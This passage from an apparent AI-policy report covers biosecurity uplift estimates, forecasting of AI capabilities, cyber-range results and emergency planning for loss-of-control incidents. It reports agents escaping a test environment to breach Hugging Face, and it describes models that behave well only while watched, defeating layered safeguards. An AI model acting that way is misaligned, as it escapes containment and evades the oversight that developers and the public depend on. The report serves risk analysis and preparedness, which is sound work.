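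Righetti then asked what would happen if AI systems passed two thresholds. The first is a randomised trial showing that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is AI helping people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. Without added safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti valued the additional harm at about $100 billion.

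Most of the increase comes from people without biology doctorates. AI would only double the share of those with doctorates who could make the virus, from 20% to 40%. But it would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make it from 1% to 11%, and there are far more of them. The number of people able to carry out the work would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. Very few of them would want to make the virus. Even among the biologists, Righetti assumed that about three in ten million would try in a given year.

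Righetti's estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic are very uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI's help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the low end with AI equals the best guess without it. This overlap does not make the increase itself doubtful, because much of the uncertainty is about inputs that AI does not change, such as the chance that an attack spreads. An error in one of these inputs would raise or lower both estimates together.

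Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, whose medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is reassuring but not independent, because they had already seen the analysis's answers. Murray and colleagues warn of the same problem with the experts who reviewed their finished models.

Righetti's uplift does not apply to every attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and that lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information may help them more. A state laboratory may gain less in relative terms because it is already highly capable, but a small improvement there could matter more.

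### Measuring one link in the laboratory

Researchers can measure how well novices do laboratory work, although no trial could measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), including Righetti as a senior author, tested 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) From June to August 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

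Participants worked on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant in the full sample either. Its members also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers later pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a modest hindrance or a substantial benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful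 than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect, so it doesn't establish that AI gives novices no help in making viruses. On the main measure, the 95% range for the ratio between the two groups went from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of roughly ten points, which is also Righetti's threshold. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed from those in Righetti's definition, but the result is too uncertain to rule out an effect of that size.

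The trial also covered only part of the chain. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that uplift in biology is hard to quantify partly because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a task rather than reading about it.

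The AI models tested in these trials are also out of date. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that human trials can take months, while AI models improve from week to week. It proposes using older trials to learn how test scores relate to uplift, then estimating the uplift of new models from their scores and saving human trials for spot checks. This would be much faster, but it only works if test scores predict uplift well. The models Hong and colleagues chose had scored well on biology tests but did not help novices finish significantly more often.

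The trial still gives threat modellers some evidence about one input, the share of novices who could do the laboratory work with mid-2025 AI models. The chances of obtaining materials, planning an attack and escaping detection all need separate evidence.

### When there is no attacker

Threat modelling is harder to apply to loss of control, because the AI system itself is the actor and the modeller has no group of attackers to count. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), presented as testimony to a Senate subcommittee, distinguishes an AI system that becomes an independent actor from one that acts as a "malicious mentor" to would-be attackers.

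A modeller can replace the number of attackers with the number of occasions on which a system could get around its limits, and replace the attacker's steps with the failures of successive safeguards. An event tree suits this well. For the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the tree starts with agents finding a way out of their test environment. It then branches on whether the developer notices, whether the people who notice understand what they are seeing, whether they stop the test and, if they don't, whether the victim detects the intrusion. The answers were yes, no, no and yes. Even without probabilities, the tree shows that only the victim's own defences prevented a worse incident, and that a rule to halt testing whenever agents reach the internet could have ended the episode weeks earlier.

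Estimating how often the events in the tree will happen is harder. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in its records amount to about one for every 47,000 records searched. At that rate, a developer that generated a million such records a year could expect about 21 break-ins, but there is little reason to think the rate would hold. The next model will be more capable, developers have presumably tightened their tests, and a search finds only what people know to look for.

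Multiplying the chances together may also give far too low an estimate of the risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If one weakness defeats them all, such as a model that can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop, they could fail together as often as one time in ten, a hundred times the estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that most models of misuse also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for the connections between inputs is laborious, because ten inputs have 45 pairs.

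People who model cyberattacks can also consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for loss of control. Without such a catalogue or past cases for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the danger a set of scenarios covers. A total risk estimate based on the paths people have thought of may be closer to a minimum than a best guess.

AI can make it hard to separate threats from vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula familiar in national security, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. A poorly defended network is normally a vulnerability, and the people who might attack it are the threat. But if developers oversee a powerful AI system badly, that vulnerability may turn the system itself into the threat. Multiplying the two as though they were separate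 would then misrepresent the problem.

Officials may do better to keep a list of assumptions and the evidence for each. Wasil and colleagues based their loss-of-control scenario on several, including that AI could rapidly accelerate AI research and that AI abilities could grow faster than the techniques for controlling them. METR's work at Anthropic is evidence for the first of these, though it gives no probability of disaster. Officials can use such a list to judge which news should worry them, though not to decide how much a treasury should spend.

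### Guesses dressed as numbers

Critics of threat models can cite considerable evidence that the numbers are guesses. Before the biology trial's results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no increase. Threat models rely on the judgement of people like these, who in this case were estimating just one well-defined step in a controlled setting.

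For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared their human panel with the simulated experts. The two gave similar probabilities for completing each step but differed widely on quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of how much AI increased the total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the number the researchers had supplied for attackers without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Righetti notes that earlier analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

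No one can check the totals against events either, because the catastrophes that AI threat models describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. Adding detail does not solve this, and participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues worried that it could give a false sense of accuracy. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues wanted a common limit that an auditor could apply to every company, but they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number.

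Two officials can agree that a model gives "meaningful" help to terrorists while one imagines a 5% increase in risk and the other a fivefold increase. Stating their estimates as numbers would expose the disagreement. People can also check numerical forecasts against results and correct them if they are wrong, as the forecasts for the biology trial were. An official who decides to do nothing about a threat has also estimated the risk, but nobody can examine that estimate if it is never stated.

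*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates the factors behind catastrophic terrorism with phrases such as "realistic possibility" and "highly likely", which British intelligence assessments tie to set ranges of probability. These phrases avoid false precision but are still precise enough for readers to understand them in roughly the same way.

How much the guesswork matters depends on the decision. In the utility example, suppose nobody knows whether 1% or 20% of the groups would try in a given year. Expected successes could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.2 without AI, and from 0.18 to 3.6 with it. Across that whole range, AI triples the figure and training the plant's staff cancels the increase, so a minister can choose between that training and a better alarm without knowing how many groups would try. But deciding whether the utility should spend $50 million a year on either requires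 knowing the size of the risk, which the model can't reliably estimate.

Officials can sometimes set a rule that doesn't rely on the least reliable estimates. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated network attack at a rate clearly above zero. They use expected harm to explain why this matters, but the rule doesn't depend on their dollar figures being right.

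Any estimate that depends on what AI can do will go out of date, often faster than the rest of the threat model. Workshop participants generally agreed that modellers should revise their work when the evidence changes, such as when a company releases a much more capable model, and not only on a fixed schedule. In the utility example, modellers would check the 0.3 estimate after every major release, while the number of plant operators who can work the pumps by hand may stay the same for years.

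## Capability forecasting: estimating what AI will be able to do and when

If the water utility's modellers revise their estimates only when a new AI model comes out, they learn that attackers are stronger on the same day the attackers get the model. Training staff to run the pumps by hand might take a year, so the utility needs an estimate of what AI will be able to do next year.

A capability forecast, unlike a capability evaluation or a scenario, needs a date, a probability or range, and a result that will later show whether it was right. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, a model anyone can download will complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in at least half its attempts. "AI will soon transform hacking" has none of these elements, so almost any outcome would fit it.

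### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast AI capabilities is to assume that the recent pace of progress will continue. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long skilled people would need to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed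 results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, which means that they double in a roughly fixed period. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did. To extend the trend, a forecaster uses

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose the best model can now do tasks that take a person 8 hours. If the doubling time is four months, there are three doublings in a year, and 8 hours become 64. If it is seven months, there are only about 1.7 doublings, and 8 hours become about 26.

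Suppose an official is drafting a budget for a team that defends hospital networks. The funding starts in a year and has to last for another year. When it starts, AI will be able to do eight working days (64 hours) of a specialist's work if the faster trend holds, or just over three days if the slower one does. By the time it runs out, the figures will be about thirteen working weeks (512 hours) and two working weeks (86 hours). The official can't tell which trend will hold, but a plan designed for the slower one would be about nine months late on the faster one, which would reach 64 hours in 12 months instead of 21. It may be sensible to ask for a reserve that the agency can spend early, and to begin with work that takes a long time and would be worth doing anyway, such as replacing old equipment.

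METR can't give officials a single correct doubling time, because the estimate depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, which produce very different forecasts when starting from the same 8-hour time horizon.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 29 hours | 110 hours |
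| Since 2023 | 131 days | 55 hours | 380 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 140 hours | 2,400 hours |

Even the middle row is uncertain. METR's 95% range for that row's doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which would put the horizon after one year between 39 and 85 hours. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same models.

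A forecaster who expects the recent pace to last would use the bottom row. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the pace probably would not last. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The argument is reasonable, since a company can expand a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. But METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is evidence against a slowdown, at least at that company. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, had already reported in December 2025 that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

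These forecasts are also becoming harder to check. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not say whether the 26-hour or the 64-hour forecast had come true. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

### Putting a score on a probability

Many of the questions officials ask have no trend to extend. Nobody can plot the number of AI systems that have escaped their developers' control against time and read off next year's figure. The forecaster has to weigh whatever evidence there is and state a probability, which others can later mark with a Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

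Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who gave the same event 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is worse than that has added nothing. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

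Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% receives a penalty of 0.36, while a forecast of 99% receives 0.98. A single score proves little, because an event with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. To find out whether an adviser forecasts well, a government needs dozens of that adviser's forecasts, written down before the outcomes are known.

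### How well forecasters have done

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which university teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Its leaders called the best 2% or so "superforecasters", and most of them continued to do well.

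The tournament also produced some of the best evidence that training can improve this skill. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour's training in how to reason about probabilities improved volunteers' scores by 6% to 11%. The gain is modest, but the training is short enough to give to a whole office. However, most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and many were about elections and conflicts, for which forecasters could look up how often similar things had happened before.

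Forecasters have done worse on AI, usually because they expected too little progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on a set of difficult mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the result was 50% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*).

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields about long-term risks to humanity. It also asked some shorter-term questions, including when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's review that year, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters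 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

Knowledge of the subject therefore helped here, which counts against any plan to forecast AI without technical people. But knowing the field does not by itself make machine-learning researchers reliable forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey the year before had put the date at 2060. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is only a collection of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should have been much closer.

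The more recent record is little better. METR's staff did not foresee how fast AI research would accelerate in 2026. Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI too, as they did when predicting how much it would help the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Perhaps people underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests but overestimate how quickly passing them will lead to practical effects, though a handful of cases can't establish that.

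### Hacking in 2026: how much warning was possible

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can be used to study how much notice a good forecast would have given of a new AI capability. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack, "The Last Ones". In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed half the steps on average.

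In November 2025, AISI's estimates would have led a minister to expect this in late 2029. AISI then estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, could complete tasks of 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 20 hours takes just over six doublings, or about 50 months. In February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which brings the expected date forward to early 2028. The first success came in April 2026.

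AISI never made this forecast, which rests on a crude calculation. The 16-minute figure is for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. On the range, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and three successes in ten attempts were enough to make news. A careful forecaster would have adjusted for both differences and given an earlier date with a wide margin of error. An official with only the headline trend would probably have made the crude calculation.

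The trend had also looked robust, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out. Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The models had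 their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

No one could have forecast the Zero Energy results from a trend, because the success rate went from zero with one model to 100% with the next. Other tests did give some warning. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any challenges in the top category, which an official could easily have found reassuring.

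Testing also takes time. AISI published another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so a model able to beat Zero Energy seems to have existed at least nine weeks before the public learned that it could. An official who assumes a capability arrives on the day it is announced will be late even with a perfect forecast.

The most useful warning may come from a less ambitious forecast of when downloadable models will match what closed models can already do. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models had roughly the same hacking ability as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials who saw Mythos Preview succeed in April could therefore have expected similar abilities between August and November in downloadable models, where no company can refuse a criminal's request. If the four-to-seven-month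 gap holds, a downloadable model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between about late January and late April 2027. This forecast could also be wrong, but it is based on something a model has already done, and hospitals and utilities can plan around its dates.

### Scoring a warning given to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a Senate subcommittee a forecast about AI and biological weapons. He said that some steps in making such weapons required specialised knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could already supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", so that many more people could carry out a large-scale biological attack. In his written testimony,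 he limited this forecast to the case where companies had not put appropriate safeguards in place.

Wasil and colleagues shortened this to a belief that AI "could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026". The dates are right, since the period runs from July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei was forecasting what AI would make possible, so the absence of any known attack doesn't show that he was wrong. But a reader of the shorter version might think he had predicted attacks.

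If the missing pieces were knowledge, his forecast was close. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) tested virologists and AI models on difficult questions about solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, while the virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

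If Amodei meant that many more people would be able to do the work, the best direct evidence is against him, at least for the start of the period. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit to novices, began in June 2025 and used models without their usual safety filters, so it came close to meeting his condition. But the trial was small, and it can't show how much the far stronger models of July 2026 would have helped the same people.

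Nobody can give the forecast a Brier score, because Amodei did not state a probability. If a senator took "substantial risk" to mean 30%, the score would be 0.49 if the forecast came true and 0.09 if it did not. For a senator who took it to mean 70%, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.49.

It would have helped if a senator had followed up by asking Amodei how likely it was that, by July 2026, a randomised trial would find that AI raised novices' success rate on a defined set of laboratory tasks by at least ten percentage points. Amodei might have declined to answer or said 40%, and the subcommittee would have learned something either way. Staff could have noted the date and checked the result then, but someone would have had to fund a trial large enough to settle the question.

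### Probabilities for events without precedent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that some AI forecasts should not inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork, however many experts contribute to it.

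A good record on questions such as elections does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate, because even a large relative error in a tiny probability barely changes the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. Over many such questions, the forecaster's error adds (q − p)² to the average score. Saying 70% when the truth is 20% adds 0.25, which would soon be noticeable. Saying 1% when the truth is one in a thousand is ten times too high, but it adds only about 0.00008, which no tournament could detect.

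Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether forecasts can legitimately justify restrictions. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a 3% estimate from a panel of forecasters gives them little to examine.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it means that an official should give very little weight to a single figure for extinction risk. But it applies less strongly to most of the forecasts a government needs, such as whether a model will beat a particular cyber range by June, because these can be checked when the date arrives. Forecasters can make hundreds of such predictions and learn from their mistakes, as IARPA's volunteers did. Checking short-term forecasts of AI in recent years has shown that they are often poor.

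Governments also can't make policy without some view of where AI is going. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views that are common in Washington. Some people think the current excitement is largely unfounded. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, see AI as a powerful but normal technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did. A third group thinks today's systems may lead to autonomous ones that people can't control. A government that spends its money on policing fraudulent AI products is acting on the first view, even if nobody has said so, and one that spends it on securing data centres is acting on something closer to the third.

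The Federation would have officials state the assumption, say what evidence would change their minds, and ask whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time. A government may be able to wait for statistics on a slow change in the job market. But by the time convincing evidence on hacking arrived in 2026, the capability already existed. A minister who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about extinction would still have to decide when to start preparing hospitals, which means guessing how soon AI might threaten them.

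### Who forecasts AI inside government

In Britain, AISI tracks the pace of AI progress, partly to inform how governments prepare. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers threats, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects how AI will affect hacking up to 2028. The NCSC's assessment team can use classified intelligence, which AISI's public trend lines do not include.

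The NCSC's annual report in November 2026 used "highly likely" in a judgement about AI-powered malware. On the British intelligence scale, that term means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. A forecast in that range would receive a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.04 if it came true, and between 0.64 and 0.81 if it did not.

Public warnings are usually vaguer. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence. It said "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

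According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by late September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illicitly resold access.

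This looks like a forecast that came true, and officials who acted on it in June had a few months' head start. But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, which someone who thought the June warning exaggerated could cite as proof. Both sides can claim to have been right because the Five Eyes had not said what would count as a transformation or how many months they meant.

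In the United States, Wasil and colleagues proposed that an AI emergency preparedness unit should forecast security-relevant capabilities and alert national security advisers. Congress has since given part of that job to the Defense Department. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described it as a panel of senior leaders that would examine the military implications of artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

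According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the committee must assess where AI is heading, analyse its risks and track what adversaries are developing. It must also develop policies for adopting AI, which may well take more of its members' time. An earlier Senate bill would have put the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge, with senior officials from across the department as members, according to Congress Docket's *S. 2604*. People of that rank could act on a forecast, but few are likely to have made one and had it scored for accuracy. AGORA's summary does not mention any duty to state probabilities or check them later.

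The timetable also looks slow. The committee has to meet every quarter, and at METR's fastest estimate, time horizons double between meetings.

The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee, but it is unclear whether it did. In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still described in the future tense how senior officials would use the committee to set policy. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

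## Emergency planning for AI incidents

A good forecast gives officials a date to be ready by, and preparedness planning is how they get ready. It is easy to confuse with prevention and regulation. A developer that keeps AI agents on test machines with no internet connection is preventing an incident. A legislature that requires every developer to do so is regulating, and the requirement applies whether or not anything goes wrong. Preparedness planning starts from the assumption that the agents got online anyway, and establishes whom the developer phones and who can switch off the servers.

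In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release could prevent a good deal of harm, but it would do nothing about an unreleased model already running on someone else's computers.

Emergency planning is worthwhile only if prevention will sometimes fail, and Brian Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that it will. He draws on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". When a system has many closely linked parts, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and faster than people can respond, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that were already prone to such accidents. Yet Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what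 to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

### What goes into a plan

An emergency plan needs a clear threshold for starting a response, but governments and developers have not agreed on one for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found gaps in detection, escalation and containment. Experts disagree about which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs are, and developers' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers rehearse their escalation procedures and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

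Whether officials declare an emergency can depend on how they define loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from the AI literature and from fields such as aviation and defence, and found no common one that officials could use. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines loss of control as an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers intended. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face meets only the first definition, because the company stopped the intrusion within days. Officials using the Singapore definition would not have declared an emergency over the breach, while those using the bill's definition would have, and would also have declared one for many ordinary software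 faults.

Stix and colleagues suggest dividing loss of control over AI into three degrees. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and plotted each by how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to stop. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The positions on the graph are rough, because they used economic impact to estimate both severity and difficulty, and the scales are arbitrary.

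Planners can still set a different response for each degree. No one will be left to respond to the strict kind, so useful planning concerns only the other two. A deviation should lead to at least a phone call. The Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation, and planners who ignored deviations would have missed the best warning of the year.

The escalation path settles who receives that call, who takes it if they are on holiday, and how soon they must pass it on. It ends at a lead agency, and in Washington there are several candidates. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the lead for AI risks across government. They assess US readiness by three capacities:

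- Situational awareness is the ability to detect, analyse and communicate new risks.
- Policy agility is the ability to change the rules quickly as threats change.
- Incident response is the ability to contain the damage.

Egan and colleagues compared the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with these capacities. They judged it a solid foundation but only a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had the authority to do what. Their nine recommendations include writing contingency plans for particular scenarios so that policy can change quickly. They argue for this partly on safety grounds and partly because they fear that a disaster would turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

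A House bill would instead put the secretary of homeland security in command. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. The secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The CNAS proposal and the bill could work together, with CAISI watching for trouble and Homeland Security leading the response, but the plan would have to say when the handover happens.

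The bill is one of several proposals for new legal powers. In November three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A day earlier Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let California order an immediate AI shutdown in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). He had vetoed a similar "kill switch" in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). By December he was planning an order to help state agencies prepare for such laws before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

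*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for risk managers, pointed out on 23 November that neither the House outline nor California's recommendations were law, and that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement. Whoever holds the power would have to interpret those terms during the emergency.

Ordering a developer to shut down a model works only if the developer is able to do it. If the model is running on rented servers, the people who can stop it work for a cloud company or a data centre. An emergency plan therefore needs to include their names and out-of-hours phone numbers, as well as those of outside experts whom the government can bring in at short notice.

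Companies have begun to plan for the public's reaction. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reports on the industry's worst-case preparations. If a government hasn't chosen its own spokesperson, a company may explain the incident to the public first.

Recovery means restoring services, checking that nothing is still running, and finding out what went wrong. Egan and colleagues recommend setting up the review process beforehand. Otherwise, the people whose actions most need explaining may design the inquiry after an incident.

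### Working out what the country would need

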